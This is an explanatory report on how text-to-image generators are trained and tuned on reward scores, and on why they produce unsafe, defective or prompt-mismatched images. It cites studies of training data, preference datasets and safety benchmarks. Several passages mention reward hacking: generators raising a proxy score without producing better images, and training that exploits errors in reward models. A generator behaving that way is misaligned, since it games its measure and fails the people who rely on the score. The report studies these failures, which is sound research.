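# Text-to-image models trained on rewards: unsafe images, visual defects and prompt mismatch

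## How text-to-image models work and where rewards come in

A text-to-image model, or generator, is a neural network that makes an image from a written description, called the prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen made the technique widely known in 2022. Current systems include OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana 2.0 and Qwen-Image-2.0 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers first train a base model on millions of captioned images. They then often tune it on a reward, a number meant to measure what people want from an image, such as beauty, accuracy to the prompt, or the absence of nudity and gore. A second neural network usually computes this number. This tuning can produce images that people measurably prefer, but it also fails in characteristic ways, because the reward is only a proxy for what people want and a generator can raise it without making better images.

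### From noise to image

Most leading generators are diffusion models trained with a method called flow matching, as Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *i1*, a Princeton study of the design choices behind such models. Training deliberately corrupts pictures with noise and teaches a network to undo the corruption. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a sample of pure random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and blend them:

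$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the picture is intact, and at $t=1$ nothing of it remains. In between, the blend travels in a straight line from picture to noise, so its direction of travel is always $\epsilon - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to predict the direction with the smallest squared error, averaged over images, noise samples and values of $t$:

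$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2$$

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the equations in this form in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, which describes the reward-tuned version of Alibaba's generator.

Making a new image means running the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, computes the predicted direction, takes a small step against it and repeats until $t=0$. One step of size $\Delta$ is

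$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

If the prediction were exact, one step would be enough, since $x_t - t(\epsilon - x_0)$ equals $x_0$. But many pictures could produce the same noisy image, and a network trained on squared error predicts their average. When the starting point is pure noise, that average is blurry, but *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a paper on making a generator's outputs more varied, notes that this one-step guess already captures the layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects. Each further step narrows down which picture it could be, and fine detail comes last. Zeng and colleagues take 250 steps in their experiments. Qwen-Image-2.0-RL takes 40, and a faster version of Qwen-Image-2.0, which Alibaba trained to imitate the slower one, takes 4.

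The usual sampler adds no randomness during generation, so the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. To get a different image for the same prompt, users draw new starting noise.

Earlier diffusion models follow a different path from picture to noise, and many predict the noise instead of the direction of travel. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, despite these differences, the main formulations all rely on a learned velocity field that carries noise to data.

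Most large generators do this work on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and restore it, and then ran diffusion in the compressed space. Stable Diffusion came out of that work. The autoencoder described in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold, so a picture 1,024 pixels square becomes a 64-by-64 grid. Each cell holds 64 numbers, which gives the grid a twelfth as many numbers as the original. A decoder turns the grid back into pixels at the end.

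### How the prompt steers the image

A text encoder, a separate network, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step. Rombach and colleagues connected the two through cross-attention, which lets each region of the noisy image draw on the words most relevant to it. Many newer designs put text and image into one sequence and process them together. Early systems used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, or the language model T5 as the encoder. *GRAN-TED* (2025), a paper on choosing text encoders, describes a shift to large language models and vision-language models, which are better at following instructions and handling prompts that combine several things. A larger encoder does not always perform much better. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, a 2-billion-parameter encoder did about as well as a 9-billion-parameter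 one from the same family.

Some systems rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the encoder. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions produces a stronger model, but one that does poorly on short prompts, and that rewriting the prompt beforehand reduces this problem. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a language model to expand a brief request into a detailed description.

Most generators then strengthen the prompt's pull with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers replace the caption with a blank for a small share of the examples, typically a tenth. The same network thereby learns to denoise with a caption and without one. At each step of generation the sampler computes both predictions and combines them:

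$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise; flow-matching models apply the same formula to the velocity. Rearranged, the right-hand side is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$. The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and guidance amplifies it by a factor the developer or user picks. At $w=0$ the model uses the prompt without amplification. Lai and colleagues write the scale as $\omega = 1+w$, so 1 means no extra guidance and 0 means ignoring the prompt. A reported "guidance scale" can follow either convention.

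Roughly, guidance favours pictures whose prompt would be easy to guess. If the network's predictions were exact, the guided estimate at a given noise level would point towards a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, whose second factor becomes more selective as $w$ rises. Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's estimates need not correspond to any classifier, so the formula is only a rough guide to how guidance behaves.

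A larger guidance scale gives sharper images that match the prompt more closely, but less variety among images made from the same prompt. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) reports that high scales often also bring oversaturated colours and unrealistic artefacts. So even before a generator is trained on rewards, adjusting its guidance scale trades fidelity to the prompt against variety and natural appearance.

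### What pre-training optimises

Pre-training teaches a model to match the distribution of its training data. Given a caption, a perfect base model sampled without guidance would produce each kind of picture as often as it occurs with that caption in the data. If one in twenty training pictures captioned "a beach at sunset" had a watermark, so would one in twenty of the pictures the model generated for that caption. Lai and colleagues explain that a likelihood objective, to which the diffusion loss is closely related, gives an infinite loss when the model assigns zero probability to something in the data. Such an objective therefore penalises a model even for leaving out a kind of picture that nobody wants.

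The training loss doesn't measure safety, beauty or what the user had in mind. Xu and colleagues note that it doesn't directly measure composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt. In the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason base models miss details of the prompt, produce offensive or unsafe content, and fall short of people's taste.

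The caption appears in the loss, so a base model learns a good deal about which words go with which pictures, but it learns this from the captioner's way of describing them. For *i1*, Zeng and colleagues used a vision-language model to caption all 168 million images in their controlled experiments, instructing it to describe each in one detailed paragraph. People asking for a picture seldom write like that, and they leave out many details that they would still mind the model getting wrong.

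Developers can change what a model learns to generate by changing its training data, without changing the loss. The Qwen team passed its first batch of images through eight filters, including one that removed "not safe for work" content and one that used CLIP to discard images that did not fit their captions. At a later stage, an aesthetic filter kept the more attractive images. Like rewards, these filters use scores to stand in for what people want, but they are applied to training images before the model generates any of its own.

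### From judgements to a tuned generator

In the standard pipeline described by Lamba and colleagues, the base model generates several candidate images for a prompt, and people or a trusted automatic judge say which is better. A reward model learns to predict these judgements. It can then score any image, usually together with its prompt, without further human input. Developers either update the generator so that its images score higher, or leave its weights unchanged and keep only the highest-scoring outputs. When they update the generator, they generally add a KL penalty, which discourages it from drifting away from the base model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the comparisons.

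*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups widely used reward models by whether they measure aesthetics, human preference, or agreement between image and text. A developer can combine several. Xu and colleagues trained three reward models for text-to-image generation, none of which scores safety. One scores agreement with the prompt, one scores aesthetics, and one scores portraits. The portrait model covers facial attractiveness, skin and hair, and faults such as a wrong number of fingers.

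Tuning raised the model's overall score from 55.23 to 57.84 on a benchmark with a scale of 0 to 100. In an arena where users vote between two anonymous images, its rating under Elo, a ranking system from chess, rose from 1115 to 1193. By the usual Elo formula, that 78-point gap means users would prefer the tuned model's image to the base model's about 61 per cent of the time.

In the standard form of this training, the reward is based only on the finished image. Each image takes dozens of denoising steps to produce, and one score can't be used to tell which steps helped or hurt the result. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), identifies this as a central difficulty of tuning image generators, and much of the work it reviews tries to distribute the reward more sensibly over the steps.

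Some generators are autoregressive, meaning they build an image as a sequence of small coded pieces, each chosen based on the earlier ones, much as a language model writes a sentence. The same reward methods apply because a reward model scores only the finished image. If anything, GRPO, the training algorithm that Liu and colleagues survey, fits these generators more naturally, because it was first used with language models. Autoregressive generators already choose at random among possible next pieces, whereas researchers had to add randomness to the flow-matching sampler before GRPO could compare different attempts at one prompt.

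### Four uses of one score

Image scores are used for filtering training data, training the generator, choosing among finished images, and evaluation. They can filter prompts as well as images. Before tuning, Xu and colleagues had the base model make a group of images for each prompt and kept only the prompts whose best and worst rewards differed enough, since the generator learns little from a group with nearly identical rewards.

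The simplest way to use a reward is to choose among finished images. For example, the system generates eight and shows the user the one with the highest score. More elaborate methods intervene earlier. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes one of a family of methods that develop several partly generated images at once, drop the unpromising ones and copy the rest. Noise optimisation searches for a starting noise that leads to a higher score. All these methods use extra computation on each request and leave the generator's weights unchanged.

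In evaluation, researchers use the score to compare generators. Much of this scoring is now automated. For example, all three benchmarks in Zeng and colleagues' controlled experiments use vision-language models to score the images.

These uses differ greatly in how strongly they optimize the score. Filtering scores each image once and discards the worst. Picking the best of eight images can exploit a flaw in the reward model only if one of the eight happens to trigger it. Training repeatedly adjusts the generator to raise the score, which can uncover errors that ordinary images seldom expose. A score that works well for filtering may therefore work poorly for training.

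The same score often serves several of these purposes. Xu and colleagues used the same reward models to select prompts and to train the generator. PickScore, a reward learned from people's choices between images, is also one of the benchmarks Liu and colleagues use to compare tuned generators. CLIP has served as a text encoder, a data filter and the basis of early reward models. If the filter, the reward and the test share an error, the test results will not reveal it.

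In 2022, Ho and Salimans raised a version of this problem with an older form of guidance, which steered images along the gradient of an image classifier. This resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, and they asked whether that explained the method's good results on classifier-based metrics. The remedy is to use a judge that had no part in the training. Xu and colleagues took their benchmark scores from a separate model, trained on more than 130,000 image-prompt pairs labelled by 80 professional artists, and checked the scores against the arena's human votes. Both tests measure which images are better, so an image can score well and still violate a safety policy.

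## Unsafe, defective and mismatched images: what each means and why untuned models make them

Suppose someone asks a generator for a photograph of a chef holding three oranges. A sixth finger on the chef's hand would be an artefact, a visible defect that nobody asked for. Four oranges would be a prompt mismatch. A naked chef would make the image unsafe under the rules of most services. One picture can have all three faults, and a picture with no artefacts that follows its prompt exactly can still be unsafe.

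Judging whether an image is defective, mismatched or unsafe takes different information. People can usually spot a sixth finger from the image alone. They need the prompt to check whether the oranges match it, and to decide whether the naked chef is unsafe, they need to know the policy and who will see the picture. Reward models usually receive the image and the prompt, but no information about the policy or the audience.

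### Unsafe by whose policy

An unsafe image shows content, such as nudity, gore, hatred or child abuse, that a stated policy forbids in the setting where the image appears. The setting matters a great deal for most of this content, but hardly at all for child sexual abuse imagery, which is illegal almost everywhere. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsafe images into nine categories, including weapons and disasters as well as nudity and violence. It points out that a developer whose policy covers only illegal material can release a model that is safe under that policy but unsafe under broader ones. In its tests, four automatic safety classifiers given the same images from one model labelled between 9.2 and 19.3 per cent of them unsafe. A rate of unsafe images therefore means little without the definition and classifier used to measure it.

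Whether the user wanted the harmful content also matters. *ART* (2024), a paper on automated safety testing, distinguishes users who deliberately write prompts to get harmful images from those who get them from harmless prompts. When a user requests a harmful image, the question is whether the system should have complied. An unrequested one is a malfunction, and it is harder to prevent with a prompt filter because the prompt contains nothing harmful to detect.

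Whether a nude image is unsafe can depend on where it appears. A museum's website might reasonably allow a convincing imitation of Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, while a homework app for children might not. NudeNet, a widely used nudity classifier, looks for exposed body parts, which can appear in paintings as well as photographs. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counts an image as harmful if NudeNet finds any body part on a list of unsafe ones, so its rule would count the imitation as harmful in both settings.

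The prompt shows whether the user asked for nudity. Someone who types "Venus in the style of Titian" should expect a nude, since Titian painted her that way. But if the prompt is "a merchant's wife in the style of Titian" and the user gets a nude, they didn't ask for it, even if the site allows nudity.

### Defects and matters of taste

Many images are ugly without being defective. Wang, Hu and colleagues gave annotators rules for what counts as a defect in *MagicMirror* (2025), a collection of about 340,000 generated images that people checked for artefacts. An image counts as normal if it merely looks fake or "AI-generated", which is a matter of style, if its flaw takes more than three seconds to find, or if its strangeness has a reasonable explanation. If something appears to break the laws of physics, annotators check whether the prompt asked for it.

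*ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 14 models, avoids part of the problem by having people rate artefacts and aesthetic quality separately. Clashing colours and crowded layouts lower the aesthetic rating, while extra limbs, warped edges and gibberish lettering lower the artefact rating. The *MagicMirror* annotators, however, were told to ignore errors in written text. This report counts garbled lettering as an artefact, but artefact rates from *MagicMirror* exclude it.

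By these rules a cartoon hand with three fingers and a thumb is usually fine, because cartoonists have drawn hands that way for a century. That convention doesn't explain a cartoon character with four digits on one hand and five on the other. In a photorealistic portrait, a hand with three fingers and a thumb is an artefact unless the prompt described a person with a missing finger. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, likewise exempt missing or extra body parts that the prompt specifies or that something in the scene plausibly hides.

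For some images, there is no standard for judging whether the anatomy is wrong. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled explanations of anatomical errors to train an artefact detector. They removed images with purely fictional anatomy, because nobody can say how many joints an invented creature's leg should have. A detector trained only on ordinary bodies may still give such an image a confident score.

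### Mismatches and open prompts

An image mismatches its prompt when some part of the prompt is false of the image. A picture of a ginger cat on a sofa matches the prompt "a cat on a sofa" even if the user wanted a black cat, because the prompt doesn't specify a colour. Likewise, a picture of a male doctor matches the prompt "a doctor". If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a man, something may well be wrong, but you can't tell that from a single image.

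This test requires reading prompts as people ordinarily mean them. Someone who asks for three apples means exactly three, so a picture of five is a mismatch, even though it strictly contains three. If a prompt asks for a cartoon character holding up five fingers, a hand with only four digits is also a mismatch, although such hands are normal in cartoons.

Generators sometimes avoid a visual defect by departing from the prompt. Wang, Hu and colleagues noticed that some models hide the difficult parts of a subject, such as hands, or leave the subject out altogether. For example, a model can avoid drawing a sixth finger by putting a person's hands in their pockets, but the image then fails to match a prompt that asked to see the hands. The automated benchmark that accompanies *MagicMirror* counts a missing subject as an artefact. Li, Gao and colleagues count it as a failure to follow the prompt,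 which seems better because the image may have no visual defect.

### When the prompt asks for something unsafe

Prompt fidelity and safety usually don't conflict. For example, a model can follow a prompt for a chef with oranges without making the chef naked. But if the prompt asks for a graphic beheading, any harmless image is a mismatch, and the image that follows the prompt most closely is also the least safe. A rating that measures only whether the image reflects the instruction, like the prompt relevance score in *ImagenWorld*, would rank the beheading highest.

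Combining two scores doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a faithful gory image gets 1 for fidelity and 0 for safety, while a toned-down version gets 0.4 and 1. If the developer multiplies the safety score by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to fidelity, the gory image wins whenever

$$1 > 0.4 + \lambda$$

that is, whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.6. Someone has to choose that weight, and no amount of data about which images match their prompts will supply it. A developer can instead decide that safety rules come first and compare fidelity only among the images that pass them.

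Open models often produce harmful images when given such prompts. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used an automated pipeline to turn news captions into unsafe prompts, and people judged 1,500 images from five models. They found harmful content in 89.2 per cent of images for gore prompts, 47.6 per cent for sexual prompts and 34.5 per cent for self-harm prompts. Some of the models were community versions altered to get round content restrictions, so these figures overstate how often developers' own releases would produce such images. Most of the harmful images for self-harm prompts showed graphic violence, which suggests that the rate was lower partly because the models had difficulty drawing what the prompts described.

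### Why base models make unsafe images

Developers get most of their training pictures from the web, which contains a lot of pornography and violence. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with accompanying text. Stability AI and its partners used parts of it to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. They found pornography, depictions of rape and racist stereotypes. They also found that harmless search words connected with women often brought up explicit images. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared captions in a smaller and a larger LAION dataset and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger one.

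In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed many of them. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and other partners. The cleanup did not change models already trained on the old version. Preference datasets, which are used to train reward models, also contain unsafe images.

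A base model reproduces whatever its training pictures pair with a phrase, so even a harmless prompt can produce sexual images. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) found that about three quarters of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for the prompt "japanese body" showed explicit nudity.

The same paper introduced I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which became the standard test for this problem. It contains 4,703 prompts by real users. The researchers found them by searching Lexica, a gallery of generated images, for words connected with seven kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Lexica matched those words to pictures, so many of the prompts don't mention the harm. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images for these prompts 39 per cent of the time. That figure is from 2022, and it didn't reflect everyday use even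 then, because the search selected prompts whose pictures matched words connected with harm.

Until recently, nobody had directly tested how much unsafe training images contributed to unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same generator repeatedly, from scratch and without any reward, changing only the training images. They generated 10,000 images with each version, using 9,000 unsafe prompts and 1,000 safe ones. When the training data contained no unsafe images, a classifier labelled 16.6 per cent of the outputs unsafe. The rate was 20.6 per cent when 1.2 per cent of the training images were unsafe, 25.5 per cent when 5 per cent were, and 26.4 per cent when 9.6 per cent were.

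The proportion of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe output rate of 20.6 per cent in a dataset of 7.9 million images and 26.2 per cent in a dataset of one million. Filtering out a fixed fraction of the unsafe images should therefore help about as much in the larger dataset as in the smaller one, and the researchers measured no loss of image quality.

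They describe the jump from 1.2 per cent of training images to 20.6 per cent of outputs as a 17-fold amplification, which is misleading because nine tenths of the test prompts were unsafe. On the safe prompts, every version produced about 1 per cent unsafe images, which is roughly the share in the original training data and within the classifier's margin of error. In this experiment, the unsafe training images mainly affected the generator's output on unsafe prompts. The results give little evidence that such images often cause safe prompts to produce unsafe outputs, though a test of a thousand safe prompts could easily miss a rare association like the one Schramowski and colleagues found.

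Even when Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6 per cent. Using filtered photographs from the web instead of the original synthetic images raised it to 23.1 per cent. Their explanation is that a generator can assemble an unsafe picture from parts it learned separately from safe ones, such as a person lying down, a kitchen knife and a red liquid. The results by category fit this explanation. Sexual content and nudity, which a model must have seen in order to generate, rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend.

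The text encoder also affects how often a model produces unsafe images. Replacing a standard CLIP encoder with SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe concepts, lowered the unsafe rate from 14.7 to 9.6 per cent on the filtered data. Fine-tuning can reduce the benefit of filtering. When the researchers fine-tuned the cleanest model on about 3,000 safe, attractive pictures, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent. They suspect that the model became better at drawing in general, including unsafe scenes.

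Chance plays a large part in any single result. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of their prompts and generated 16 images for each with the cleanest model. For 57 per cent of the prompts no image was unsafe, for 2 per cent every image was, and for the rest the result depended on the starting noise. A tester who makes one image per prompt will therefore miss many prompts that can produce unsafe images. The 2026 paper on safety steering generates ten images for each I2P prompt and reports both the share of unsafe images and the share of prompts with at least one. These figures can differ widely. If each image had an independent 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 40 per cent of prompts would produce at least one unsafe image in ten.

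*InGuard* (2026), a paper from a group at Alibaba, reports how often five current open-weight generators, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, produce unsafe images. An automatic judge flagged at most 3.2 per cent of images from any group of harmless prompts, even though some of those prompts were written to come close to forbidden content. On I2P's sexual prompts, the rate ranged from 3.2 per cent for FLUX.2-klein-base-9B to 16.5 per cent for Z-Image-Turbo. Most of the five models had some further tuning after pre-training, so these rates describe released models more than raw base models.

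Across 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, Friedrich and colleagues found that newer models produced unsafe images more often. On a set of mostly unsafe prompts, the rate rose by about 6 percentage points a year. This could be because newer models have weaker safeguards or because they follow prompts better, including unsafe ones.

### Why hands go wrong

Hands are the most common problem in all five collections of labelled artefacts that *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares. In the validation images of Wang, Zhang and Zhang, they account for 4,875 of the 7,528 badly drawn body parts. *ArtifactLens* says this is because hands are small and intricate. They also bend, overlap and disappear behind objects, so the number of visible fingers varies a lot between training pictures.

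The training loss penalises structural flaws only slightly, because it averages squared error over the whole image and the flaws tend to be tiny. A sixth finger may add less to the loss than a slightly wrong shade on the wall behind it. In the test set of Li, Gao and colleagues, the median box around a flaw covers about 1,224 square pixels (35 by 35), which is 0.12 per cent of a 1,024-by-1,024 image. On the 64-by-64 compressed grid that Qwen-Image-2.0 uses, that is about five of the 4,096 cells.

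Compression loses some detail before the generator starts. The autoencoder in the first Stable Diffusion models replaced the 192 colour values of each 8-by-8 patch with 4 numbers, a 48-fold reduction, compared with 12-fold in Qwen-Image-2.0. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) found that storing 16 numbers per patch restored images more accurately than storing 4. Heavy compression smears small faces and lettering, and the decoder can only approximate the missing detail. Compression is a less likely cause of extra fingers, because they are usually quite sharp.

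Sampling also adds errors. Each denoising step moves the image in a straight line, but the correct path may curve, so using fewer steps leads to larger deviations. The early steps set the layout while the image is still blurry. If that layout has room for six fingers, later steps tend to add knuckles and nails to all six.

Visual defects also have a deeper cause, which more steps wouldn't fix. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on simple pictures in which each shape appeared at most once. The model sometimes drew the same shape twice. The training pictures form separate clusters with nothing in between, but a neural network changes its predictions smoothly from one cluster to the next, so some samples end up in the gap even if the training data is perfectly clean. For hands, such a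 sample could blend two finger positions that are each fine alone.

Annotators for *MagicMirror* found artefacts in 37.0 per cent of images from FLUX.1-dev, 42.1 per cent from Midjourney v6 and 60.4 per cent from Stable Diffusion 3. Wang, Hu and colleagues also trained an automatic assessor and ran it on images from 14 models, using 800 harder prompts about people, animals and objects. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 did best, with about 63 per cent of its images passing. On the prompts about people, only 45 per cent of its images passed the assessor's check for human anatomy.

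These automated figures are rough. On images that people had labelled, the assessor caught 64 per cent of the defective ones, and 78 per cent of those it flagged were defective. General-purpose judges also make mistakes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about anatomy in 82 per cent of cases.

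The models are also at least a generation old, but newer models still produce artefacts. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether vision-language models notice obvious defects, includes flawed images from Imagen 4, Midjourney and other models. Because the images were chosen for their flaws, the test doesn't show how often defects occur. Newer models don't always do better, either. FLUX.1-dev had fewer artefacts than the more recent Seedream 3.0 and Qwen-Image. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to FLUX.1-dev's tendency to draw people in common, stable poses, whereas Seedream's richer scenes left more room for errors.

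### Why images miss the prompt

The text attached to a picture on the web often describes it badly. It may be a product code or a joke, and it seldom mentions where things are or how many there are. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL-E 3 paper, Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023) argued that poor captions were a main reason generators ignored parts of their prompts. They trained a model to write detailed captions, and generators trained on those captions followed prompts better. Most developers have since done something similar, so their training data now contains the captioning model's mistakes instead of the web's.

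The text encoder can lose information that the prompt contains. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP and similar models could tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP did little better than chance on relations like this because it was trained to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of unrelated ones, which usually requires only identifying the objects, such as a horse and grass. The language models that newer generators use as encoders preserve word order much better.

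Even with a good encoder, the generator has to attach each property to the right object. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", only learned patterns of attention between image and words stop the sphere from coming out red. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) showed that Stable Diffusion often gave one object's colour to another or left out an object entirely. Unusual combinations are especially hard because the attention pattern competes with what the model has learned about how things normally look.

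Counting combines several of these difficulties. Captions rarely give exact numbers for more than a few objects, and Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, found that CLIP handled numbers poorly until they trained it on miscounted captions. The generator also sets the layout early, when seven oranges are still a single blur.

Current models follow prompts much better than Stable Diffusion did, but they still get some fairly simple requests wrong. GenEval, a benchmark by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), uses an object detector to check images against short prompts such as "a photo of four clocks". The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives GenEval results for Alibaba's Qwen-Image before reward tuning. The model drew a single requested object correctly 99 per cent of the time, got the count right in 89 per cent of cases, and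 gave two objects their correct colours in 77 per cent. When a prompt asked for one object to the left of or above another, the model placed them correctly 76 per cent of the time.

Models also struggle with longer and more technical requests. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues found that the models in *ImagenWorld* did well on artworks and photorealistic scenes but struggled with screenshots and information graphics, where a label pointing to the wrong part makes the whole image useless. Qwen-Image was the exception on text-heavy images, and its developers had created synthetic training images for that purpose. This suggests that at least some of these failures come from the training data and could be fixed with better data before any training on rewards.

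## How people's judgements of images become a reward score

A preference reward is the score from a reward model trained on people's judgements of images. What it measures depends heavily on the question those people answered and the images they judged.

### Questions for raters

The simplest questions to ask people about an image have answers that anyone can check. For *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make about 27,500 images from prompts such as "two green dogs in a city". Labellers saw three images at a time and marked each good or bad, judging only whether it matched the prompt. They marked 70 per cent of the images good when the prompt specified only a colour, but 34 per cent when it specified only a number. A reward trained on these labels covers little beyond colours, counts and backgrounds. For artistic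 or open-ended prompts, Lee and colleagues recommended asking people to rank images instead.

Most later datasets record which image people prefer. Some of the first such datasets used choices that people were making anyway. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, downloaded the history of a channel on the chat service Discord. In that channel, a bot made several images for each prompt, and users sent their favourite back for refinement. The resulting 25,205 choices make up the first Human Preference Dataset (HPD).

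Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for *Pick-a-Pic* to collect choices on a larger scale. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again. Users log in with a Gmail or Discord account but appear in the published data only as anonymised IDs. The researchers trained PickScore on 583,747 of these comparisons, from 4,375 users.

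People who write their own prompts know what they wanted, while a paid rater has to guess. But they also decide which prompts the dataset contains. According to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), prompts that occur more than 50 times make up less than 5 per cent of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but account for 35 per cent of the comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving comparisons from common prompts less weight in training.

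Whoever writes the instructions for paid raters has to decide how they should judge a beautiful image that ignores the prompt. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had raters grade each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity (whether it looks right and has no errors) and its overall quality. The raters then sorted the four to nine images for each prompt into five slots, from best to worst. In most cases, they had to put fidelity and harmlessness ahead of the match to the prompt.

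For the second Human Preference Dataset, HPDv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 contractors to rank images and told them to put looks first. In one of their examples, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurry cat with a malformed body. The contractors were to rely on the prompt mainly when the images appealed to them about equally. A reward trained on these rankings can end up penalizing an image less for ignoring the prompt than for being ugly. That partly reflects the instructions, so it's weak evidence that users have the same priorities.

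HPDv2 took many of its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts typed by real users, and used ChatGPT to rewrite them as plain sentences with fewer style words. About 15 per cent of the original DiffusionDB prompts named one fantasy illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. In the training data, one rater ranked four images for each prompt, and each ranking gave six pairs, for a total of 645,090 comparisons.

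The 2025 successor, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons and includes images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, except for images from the commercial generator Midjourney, where they used its users' own picks. Of the pairs their raters judged, they trained only on those with agreement above 95 per cent. This removes a lot of noise, but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

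When raters only choose between two images, they don't record their reasons. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had raters click on every defect and every place where the image departed from the prompt, then on the words that the image got wrong. Finally, the raters scored plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. Three people did this for each of about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images, which took around 3,000 hours, or more than three minutes per person per image. PickScore's scores for the test images correlated at 0.35 with the ratings for matching the prompt, but at only 0.01 with those for plausibility.

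A vision-language model can produce similar detail much more cheaply. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, had GPT-4 Vision rate images for following the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, with a written reason for each rating. The resulting dataset, VisionPrefer, contains 1.2 million preferences. A reward model trained on it predicted people's choices about as well as PickScore did. The written reasons are less dependable. In one published example, GPT-4 Vision's comment on fidelity describes a toy giraffe as neither dancing nor wearing a ballet skirt, while its comment on harmlessness describes the same giraffe as doing both.

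### Where safety comes in

Most of these projects kept unsafe images out of the data, or tried to, and did not ask raters to judge them.

| Data | Did raters judge safety? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' good/bad labels | No | None |
| Pick-a-Pic | No | None, apart from filtering |
| ImageReward | Yes, with checkboxes | Only through the ranking |
| HPDv2 | No | None, apart from filtering |
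| HPDv3 | Not among the stated criteria | None stated |
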